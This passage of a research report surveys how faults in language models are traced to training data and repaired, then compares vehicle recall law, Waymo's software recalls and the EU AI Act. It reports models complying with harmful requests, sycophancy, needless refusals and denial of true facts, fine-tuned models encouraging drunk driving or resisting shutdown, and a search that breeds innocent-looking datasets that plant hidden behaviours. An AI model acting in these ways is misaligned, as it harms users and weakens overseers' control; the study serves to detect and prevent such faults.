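| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These rates describe prompts that the search selected because they caused failures, so they do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.1, for example, does not refuse every harmless request. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed failures.

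The failures kept occurring when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, generally at rates still in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the Claude models fail much less often, so people who use Claude through Anthropic's own app probably see fewer failures than these tests suggest.

### TURF, which traces a failure to the data

The researchers' other tool, TURF, needs the training data. For every training example, a language model first lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the answer. TURF then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.

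One judging model describes the attributes of a bad answer without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the attributes most responsible for the failure. TURF finds the 1,000 closest matches to these among the attributes of the training answers and counts how often each group of prompt attributes appears alongside them. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

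Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user had merely phrased a question elaborately. TURF pointed to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. A word search supported this. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 percent of them in one coding dataset.

However, the counts can be misleading because TURF does not correct for how common an attribute is. An attribute found in 60 percent of all training prompts would score about 600 by chance, so a much lower count for a rare attribute can be stronger evidence. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models, and TURF traced this to questions about who created a model, with a count of 212. Only 220 of the 940,000 training prompts are about the model's identity, so chance alone would produce a count below one.

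Even a strong association does not prove that the data caused the failure. Murray and colleagues tested some of their diagnoses by adding the suspected trigger to ordinary questions. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23 percent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other maths datasets. Most answers in that dataset call a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run, so the model invents the library's output. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning made the model use the library 50 percent more often and lowered its accuracy. This behaviour persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning on maths.

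In a similar test, the researchers rewrote logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The results for Qwen2, a model from another developer, changed little, so the rewritten questions were probably not harder in themselves.

### Repairing the rejection of true facts

Tülu 3 tended to deny true facts about inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. Murray and colleagues went beyond tracing this failure by changing the data and retraining the model.

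The suspected source was CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. In these examples, the form of the question predicts a denial as well as the false claim does, so the model can learn to deny the premise of any question in that form, even when it is true.

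The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and of balancing examples, in which the model correctly answered a question about a true invention. Either removing the original examples or adding balancing ones made the model reject true facts less often. Removing the rest of CoCoNot lowered the rejection rate further, which suggests that the wider dataset had made the model more inclined to contradict people in general.

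After the repairs, every version of the model still rejected false claims more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers' wording implies that this includes the versions trained without any of the 250 examples. If so, the model did not need those examples to recognise a false claim, and removing them would have done little harm, at least on this test.

But Murray and colleagues report only the repaired models' rejection of true and false claims about inventions. They give no results for coding, mathematics, safety or other kinds of pushback. These missing results matter especially for the removal of all of CoCoNot, because Lambert and colleagues had documented that prompts like CoCoNot's contrasting examples helped stop the model from refusing safe requests. Deleting the whole dataset to make the model less contradictory could therefore make it refuse too much. Outsiders can learn of this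 risk because Ai2 published its reasons along with its data, and they could check for it with the tests Ai2 also released.

The repaired models had also received only supervised fine-tuning, while the finished Tülu 3 then goes through preference training and reinforcement learning. When the researchers measured other accidental habits after each stage, some grew stronger and others weaker, with no pattern they could predict. The size of the repair's effect on a finished model is therefore unknown.

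Placing example conversations before the question made Tülu 3 deny fewer true facts, even when the examples were unrelated or showed the model contradicting users. A developer who added an instruction to stop these denials and then saw fewer of them might credit the wording when any extra text would have helped.

### Faults concentrated in some examples, and faults spread across all of them

Removing 250 examples works only if a fault comes from a limited part of the data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes another such case in OLMo 2, an Ai2 model with public training data. In preference training, a model sees two answers to each prompt and learns to favour the one marked as better. After this training, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

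Researchers Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri averaged the difference in the model's activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals to get a direction, b. For each training pair, they computed the same kind of difference, d, between the preferred and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by cos(b, d), which is highest when a pair pushes the model in the direction of the fault. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request.

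Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63 percent. Xiao and Aranguri found no loss in maths or instruction-following and no increase in refusals of safe requests. Swapping the labels on the same pairs instead, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly lowered the maths score.

The same method failed on sycophancy in the later OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Preference training raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not lower it, and the researchers found no example of the behaviour in the data.

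The cause lay in which models had written the answers. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The quantity

ln(s_C / s_R),

where s_C is how often the writer of the preferred answers gave in to users and s_R is the same rate for the writer of the rejected ones, explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. With the original Qwen pair the rate was 35 percent, and with the labels reversed it was 0.6 percent. Reversing the labels is not a practical repair, since it would teach the model to prefer the weaker answers. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers with similar rates of sycophancy.

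They could not make this calculation for Tülu 3's original preference data because the release does not specify which model wrote each answer. Even when every training example is public, the release may lack information needed to explain a fault.

### Retraining without flagged examples

A training example can also teach an unintended lesson along with the intended one. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (June 2026) looked for such examples among 200 they used to teach a small Llama model when to refuse. Half showed refusals of harmful requests and half showed helpful answers to harmless ones.

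The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's activations, then estimated how one training step on each example would change the weight of each feature. By this estimate, training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog would strengthen the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended, but would also weaken the link between requests about copyright permission and refusal. The formula is a rough guide, as it predicted only 64 to 70 percent of refusals and non-refusals correctly.

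The researchers flagged examples whose main effect seemed to fall on the wrong feature, removed them and retrained. In one version a numerical rule chose what to remove, and in another a person reviewed the flagged examples. These counts, worked out from the published precision and recall, come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts:

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
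|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 points, almost entirely by reducing needless refusals. The original model was still slightly more accurate, although it let through far more harmful requests. The gain is only nine prompts in a single training run, and Habibi and colleagues did not compare it with removing the same number of examples at random. If the reviewer removed more refusals than helpful answers, the model might have refused less often no matter which refusals were removed.

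### Answers the model wrote for itself

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of checks for attribution methods in this setting. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause by rewarding a small Qwen model for including the nonsense word "QZXBT" in some of its early answers to prompts containing "frobnitz".

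In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the specially rewarded answers from training reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. Removing the right answers could therefore reduce the behaviour, and the question was whether attribution could find them.

Standard methods compare gradients, which describe how strongly and in what direction an example pushes the model's weights. About 40 percent of the answers these methods picked were responsible for the behaviour, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking answers by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three training runs.

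The training algorithm explains why. It compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt and adjusts the model in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A bonus for some answers creates differences, so the training steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients whatever the bonus rewards. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, but not the answers that taught it the nonsense word.

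Measuring each answer separately gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs with identical settings. When Nautiyal drew a new set of answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A developer who ran the analysis once could have concluded either that the method worked or that it was no better than guessing. The experiment used one small model and one planted word, so other methods or behaviours might give clearer results. In the goblin case, OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing reward scores instead of tracing individual answers.

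Nautiyal also had to analyse newly generated answers because the training logs had not kept the original ones. Outsiders studying Tülu 3 have a similar problem, because Ai2's list of released datasets includes the reinforcement-learning tasks but not the answers the model wrote during training. To trace a fault to that stage, they would have to run it again and record the answers.

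## Predicting what a training dataset will change before it is used

The studies of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 traced faults back to the training data that caused them. A developer who repairs a model by changing its training data also has to predict everything the new data will change in the model's behavior. Until recently nobody could measure how well people do this, because researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, such as the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) described a way to produce thousands of such datasets and tested whether people and language models could predict their effects.

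### Searching for ordinary-looking data with surprising effects

Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that met three criteria. The first, elicitation, is that training on the dataset makes a model show a chosen behaviour more often. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset, asked it between 75 and 96 test questions, and had a language model score each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The dataset met the criterion if the fine-tuned model's average score was above the original model's 95 percent confidence interval.

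Naturalness measures how closely a dataset resembles real post-training data. A language model compared datasets in pairs and chose the more realistic one, and each dataset's rating came from 16 comparisons. Surprisingness measures how unexpected the effect would be to someone who reads the data. Three GPT-5.6 models read each dataset in full and predicted which of eight listed behaviours it would cause. The score is the fraction of the three that predicted wrongly.

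The eight behaviours were encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, answering as if from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, recommending academic careers, and siding with a superior civilisation against humanity.

The researchers used four search methods. One of them works like selective breeding. It starts with 200 short descriptions of possible datasets for each behaviour. A language model writes three datasets of about 150 examples from each description, and the researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on every one. Each description then gets a fitness score,

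fitness = b^0.8 × e^0.2,

where b is how harmless and ordinary the datasets look to a judging model and e is how strongly they cause the behaviour. Doubling b raises the fitness by 74 percent, while doubling e raises it by only 15 percent, so the search favours innocent-looking data over strong effects. The fittest descriptions survive, a language model makes small edits to others, and the cycle repeats 40 times. Across all eight behaviours, this took about 190,000 trial fine-tunes.

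Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that they teach the behaviour. The remaining two start from a model instructed to show the behaviour. One collects the model's answers to unrelated questions and discards any that hint at the behaviour. The other picks existing answers that the model is more likely to give with the instructions than without them.

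A search like this can find candidates that its judges wrongly score as successes, so the researchers rescored the results with stronger models that had played no part in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still caused the intended behaviour.

One of these datasets contains dinner advice and similar everyday help, in a relaxed and reassuring tone. After training on it, the small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Its average score for encouraging drunk driving rose from 0.102 before training to 0.224 after. None of the three GPT-5.6 models had predicted this increase. In hindsight, the reassuring tone may explain it, but many harmless datasets also have a reassuring tone.

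### How well people and models predicted the effects

The researchers asked 25 people who work in machine learning to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant saw nine datasets, including one that openly showed its behaviour as an attention check. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open the full 150, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Four people failed the attention check. Of the 21 who remained, 13 were PhD students and three had finished a doctorate or were postdocs. These 21 typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and opened the full version about a third of the time.

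After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. They therefore fine-tuned the small model twice more on each dataset and accepted any behaviour that appeared both times, as well as the one the dataset was built to cause. On average about four of the eight options were then correct, which is why guessing scores 50 percent:

| What counts as correct | Guessing | Participants | GPT-5.6 Sol |
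|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

With 168 predictions, the participants' scores are uncertain by about 7 points either way, so they probably did slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were right.

The headline figures of 63 and 86 percent are easy to misread because about 67 percent of the study's datasets made the small model more likely to resist shutdown, whatever they were built to do. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any data, would have beaten the participants. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to name the intended behaviour, it answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of 82 cases, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Ye and colleagues think that almost any of their datasets makes the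 small model more willing to discuss its own shutdown instead of giving a stock reply. The second row of the table is a better measure of who understood a particular dataset, and GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead there.

The model's 57 percent also depends on how the researchers chose the 64 datasets. They took equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three of their GPT-5.6 models had identified, which fixed those three models' average score at 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, given more time to reason for the comparison with people. Its score on a fresh batch could be quite different. Comparing the model with people on the same datasets is more informative, though it read all 150 examples each time and most people did not.

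Both forecasters had an easier task than a developer does, because they knew the answer was on a list of eight. Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and make up to four guesses without a list. Its best guess clearly matched the intended behaviour for 19 percent of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37 percent. The datasets were also tiny. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data has more than 6,000 times as many prompts as one of them, so nobody could read it in the same way.

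In other respects the task was harder than a developer's. The search had favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, while data for an ordinary repair is not selected that way. The side effects were also often weak. The participants were judging unfamiliar data for a model they had not trained, so the study cannot show how well developers could predict the effects of their own training, such as the business training Anthropic gave Opus 4.7.

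### Whether past training runs help

No study in this area compares a developer's own staff with outsiders. The nearest evidence concerns a simpler kind of forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and gave language models each run's settings, code and the first 20 percent of its curve, which tracks either the loss (how badly the model being trained predicts its training text) or the reward. The language models had to predict the rest of the curve.

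Adding written records of related past runs to the prompt cut the language models' error in predicting loss curves by 39 percent. A developer could give such records to an outside auditor. General knowledge of training also helped a lot. In one set of 36 pairs of runs that differed by a change to the code, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted from a description which run in each pair would do better.

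Loss and reward are much easier to forecast than side effects, because the developer already knows what to measure. A model can start talking about goblins even when its loss falls exactly as expected. Even for loss and reward, no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

### Forecasts from the model's activations

A dataset's effect depends partly on the model that learns from it, so several groups have tried running the data through the model before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used a method close to activation steering. The untrained model reads each training example, and the researchers save its hidden state at the last token. They average these states over the n examples,

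h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ,

and then add the average to the model's activations a while it answers test questions:

ã = a + α h̄,

where α sets the strength. They do this at every layer. If the altered model favours pandas, the method predicts that training on the data will produce a model that favours pandas.

They tested this on datasets that shift a model's preferences without ever mentioning the thing it comes to prefer. These are the percentages of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader:

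| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but not the size of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted 23.2 percent for pandas and training produced 63.4 percent. Keyword searches and a reading of the data by GPT-4o detected nothing in any of these cases, so the method does pick up something they miss.

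The good predictions are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which result was best. For Reagan, no listed value of α gives a prediction near 98 percent. The predicted rate was 15 to 19 percent at α = 1 and 18 to 21 percent at α = 2, then dropped at α = 3 because the model's text began to break down. The method may therefore be unable to predict very large effects. The researchers add that every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, and that prediction would be harder if normal data were mixed in.

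The method's advantage is that it costs less than fine-tuning. For the panda data, a prediction took 449 seconds on one GPU and the fine-tune took 2,519 seconds. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about 31 cents instead of $1.75. For one small dataset, a developer would do better to run the fine-tune and see the real result. The saving matters more with thousands of candidate datasets or a very large model.

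Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, made a more systematic test. They drew up a list of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models to follow one value at a time, using both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They then measured how training on one value changed the model's behaviour on the others, in about 11,000 scenarios where two values conflict. If a is how well the model followed a value before training and a′ is how well it did so afterwards, the effect is

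(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for an improvement, and (a′ − a) / a for a decline.

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the remaining gap and scores 0.5.

To forecast these effects, the researchers measured how similar each pair of values is, assuming that training on one value also strengthens similar ones. Forecasts based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results. The best methods compared the model's activations on answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. They reached 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. Even a perfect measure of similarity could not exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on value A can affect value B more than training on B affects A.

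The forecasts could be made without knowing the training data or the tests. Liu and colleagues had the model write its own example answers before training, and better examples barely improved the results. An outsider with a model's weights could therefore make the same forecast as its developer. Someone without the weights might use a different model, since the pattern of similarities was much the same in all four models (average correlation 0.84). Nobody has checked whether closed models share this pattern.

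### Forecasts for a dataset nobody designed to surprise

The most accurate published predictions are for Dolci, the public preference dataset behind the OLMo 3 models, which has about 260,000 pairs of answers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran the pairs through a version of Llama 3.1 8B before training and used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which OpenAI found its toxic persona, to list the features active in each answer. They predicted that groups of features more common in the preferred answers would become more common in the trained model. Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in what training changed, compared with 58 percent for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt.

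Preference data suits this approach because each pair shows what training will encourage and discourage. The researchers also measured the changes on prompts taken from Dolci. Ye and colleagues studied the harder question of what changes on subjects the data does not cover, so the two accuracy figures are not comparable.

Still, the method found side effects that Dolci's builders had presumably not intended. Some of the preferred answers complied with harmful requests framed as fiction, and training on Dolci did make the model more likely to comply with them. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the research, describes a fault that ordinary tests missed. The trained model's overall sycophancy had hardly changed, but the model had begun to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire sells the tool and chose which examples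 to publish.

Goodfire reports that it could not fully remove every side effect it predicted. It could restore the model's refusals while keeping a similar gain in performance. But it could only partly reduce the flattery about physics and another learned habit, inventing web links on sensitive subjects, even though the researchers knew what the data would teach and which examples were responsible.

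### Trial fine-tuning

A developer can train a copy of the model on the new data and test that copy instead of forecasting the changes. For small datasets, this takes so little compute that Ye and colleagues could do 190,000 trial runs. Testing the copy also measures the actual effects, including large ones like the jump in enthusiasm for Reagan.

When the final model takes too much compute to train repeatedly, the developer can run the trial on a smaller one. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on the datasets they had found with Qwen3-1.7B. The side effect appeared in Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times as large, for 82 percent of the datasets, and in all five models for 72 percent. When none of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified the effect, it appeared in all five models only 53 percent of the time, so small trials are least dependable for side effects that are also hard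 to predict by reading the data.

These figures cover only side effects that the small model showed, so they don't measure how often a larger model develops a fault that the small one never had. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to worry about such faults, since among open models only very large ones have shown it consistently.

One trial is also not enough. Ye and colleagues took 540 datasets from an extended version of their collection, all of which had passed a strict test for their intended side effect, and trained the small model on each again. Only 66 percent passed a second time. Part of the drop is expected, because some of the datasets selected for high scores had scored well by luck. But the drop also means the same data can produce a visible side effect in one run and not in the next, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

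A trial also needs a comparison model trained on ordinary data. Otherwise, a developer could blame the new dataset for something that almost any fine-tuning would do. Fine-tuning on ordinary data from Tülu 3 was enough to push some of the eight behaviours above the original model's normal range. The tests also have to cover the right behaviours, including ones the dataset was not meant to cause. When the researchers tested the 540 datasets on 18 behaviours instead of one, 96 percent of those that still had their intended effect also caused at least one other behaviour, and the average was four.

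Knowing the training pipeline matters more for a trial than for any of the forecasts. Clarke and colleagues found that data that looks harmless alone can cause a fault when mixed with clean examples, so a realistic trial has to include the rest of the training mixture. It also has to start from the right saved version of the model and continue through the later training stages, which can strengthen or weaken a habit. Outsiders can fine-tune some finished commercial models through a paid service, as researchers did with GPT-4o in several studies of insecure code, but they cannot add data partway through the original training.

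Even a developer can't test every combination of values. Liu and colleagues needed 460 training runs to study their 66 values one at a time. Testing every pair would take 2,145 runs for a single model and training method, not counting larger combinations. A forecast with a correlation of 0.45 is too weak to justify approving any of those combinations, but it could help a developer decide which to try first.

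## Vehicle recalls and the EU AI Act, where one body finds the fault and another repairs it

Anthropic and OpenAI diagnosed their own models' faults, chose the repairs and decided when a repair was good enough. The law sometimes gives these tasks to different bodies. In the United States, the government can declare a vehicle defective, the manufacturer chooses the remedy, and the government can later find that remedy inadequate. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers over general-purpose AI models. Under US medical-device law, a regulator can approve a change and its tests before the manufacturer makes the change.

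### The steps of a US vehicle recall

Federal law gives recall powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who exercises them through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall can have up to five steps:

1. Someone decides that a safety defect exists. Section 30118 in title 49 of the U.S. Code allows two routes. A manufacturer that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it affects safety, must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners. Alternatively, NHTSA can reach an initial decision through its own tests or investigation.
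2. If NHTSA acts first, the manufacturer and anyone else with an interest can respond. NHTSA then makes a final decision and, if it finds a defect, orders the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy it.
3. The manufacturer chooses the remedy. Section 30120 of the U.S. Code lets it repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, less depreciation.
4. The manufacturer files its plan with NHTSA, which publishes it. Section 30120 does not require NHTSA to approve the plan or test the repair first.
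5. If the repair is not adequate within a reasonable time, the manufacturer must replace the vehicle or refund the price. NHTSA can also hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duties, and any interested person can apply for one. If the manufacturer has fallen short, NHTSA must order it to take "specified action".

In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could establish a defect from a record of failures without identifying the engineering cause. To diagnose a defect, the agency therefore needs good incident reports more than design files.

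The routine checks on a remedy are also limited. Manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly and then annual reports on each recall, and NHTSA publishes the percentage of vehicles that have received the remedy, but this percentage doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

Congress wrote these rules for vehicles that manufacturers sell. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its whole fleet, so it has no buyers to notify or refund. If one of its repairs fails, two of the law's three remedies have little effect, and NHTSA has to rely mainly on its power to order specific action.

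### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software had long included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car.

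This was the kind of side effect that Sculley and colleagues described at Google. The older features had not caused this behaviour until another part of the system started giving them different inputs. Waymo does not specify whether the new prediction method came from retraining a model or rewriting code.

Several outsiders noticed the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a single incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been others. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. But Waymo's engineers, looking into a rise in such incidents also in October, traced the behaviour to the August release, which an outsider could hardly have done without the software's version history and internal records.

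Waymo decided on 30 October to issue an urgent update and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reports "successful validation" beforehand but does not describe the tests.

Every affected car had the fix by the time Waymo filed the recall, so the completion rate was already 100 percent. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, calls the recall voluntary.

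### Whether the school-bus repair worked

The first complaints that the repair had failed were ambiguous. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five violations occurred after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. But Waymo had only begun installing the update that day, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

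That cannot explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating these and similar cases to determine the probable cause. Its role is limited to diagnosis, since it can recommend changes but cannot order them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a completed recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

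The repair therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them much rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. About 50 weeks then passed before the query, perhaps 35 of them when schools were in session. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the start of the query, and the repair cut the weekly rate by 70 percent, the later period would contain as many incidents as 10.5 weeks at the old rate (35 × 0.3). That is still more than the nine weeks before the repair. A growing fleet would add to the later total.

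Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post adds that the query is not a finding of fault and that NHTSA's total count is not public. Citations are a weak measure because a car gets one only if somebody records the violation and the authorities act on it.

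A fair judgement requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met as well as how many they passed. For example, being 95 percent confident that the cars now wrongly pass fewer than one bus in 10,000 would require about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A school district can count violations, but Waymo's logs are the obvious source for the number of encounters. NHTSA can ask for that number without learning anything about how Waymo builds its software.

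The violations may also have more than one cause. Waymo's diagnosis explains cars that stop for a bus and then move off because their software classifies them as blocking it. A car that fails to detect the stop arm would need a different repair.

### The recalls of 2026

Waymo has since recalled its software four more times:

| Filed | Fault | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | On faster roads, may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Under development; tighter limits on driving in bad weather, and updated maps |
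| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones and drives at speed | Under development; limits on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | Under development; no freeway trips |
| November 2026 | Does not stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand | Already installed |

In three of the four cases, Waymo declared the defect before it had finished the repair, which the law allows. In the flooding recall, for example, NHTSA listed the remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report, but did not prescribe what the remedy should be.

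Until a remedy is ready, Waymo keeps its cars out of the situations where they fail. Like an output filter on a language model, this restriction requires knowing only what triggers the failure, and it leaves the underlying fault in place. Riders lose service in the meantime, including all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

The construction-zone recall began with six incidents in Phoenix in April, when Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then relaxed the limits after making operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo identified two causes: some cars had failed to recognise the zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

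The two versions of Waymo's recall filing show how little the law requires a manufacturer to disclose before it uses a repair. In the original, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, Waymo promised only unspecified "software improvements" and new operating procedures. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returning to the freeways on 25 June, so the public description of the repair came a week after the cars began returning. Waymo may have told NHTSA more in private.

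By 29 June, every Waymo car that could drive without a human had the new software. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

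Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the two November recalls were announced on Friday the 20th. They cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had no fix for the closed-lane problem other than keeping its cars off freeways. The June repair probably left part of the original fault in place, but some of the new incidents may not be failures of that repair, because the November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall did not.

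The school-bus repair and the June repair both changed the software's priorities. Staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above clearing the way, and construction zones rank higher relative to other freeway hazards. Such changes can easily have side effects. A car that is slower to clear the way might block an ambulance, and a car that gives higher priority to avoiding cones might respond worse to debris. Waymo doesn't mention either risk, or any test for them, in its filings. NHTSA's query concerns the school-bus violations that remained, so a new fault caused by the repair would probably need a separate investigation.

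### The European Commission's powers over AI models

Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the enforcement powers a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents, including the technical documentation that the Act requires. This must cover the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from, so it records much of what this report calls pipeline knowledge. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts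 to carry out the evaluation, and request access through an interface or to the source code.

Article 93 covers what happens next. The Commission can request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its duties under the Act;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

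These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As the Article is worded, only a request for mitigation depends on an evaluation. The Commission may request a withdrawal whenever it is "necessary and appropriate", although the provider has a right to be heard.

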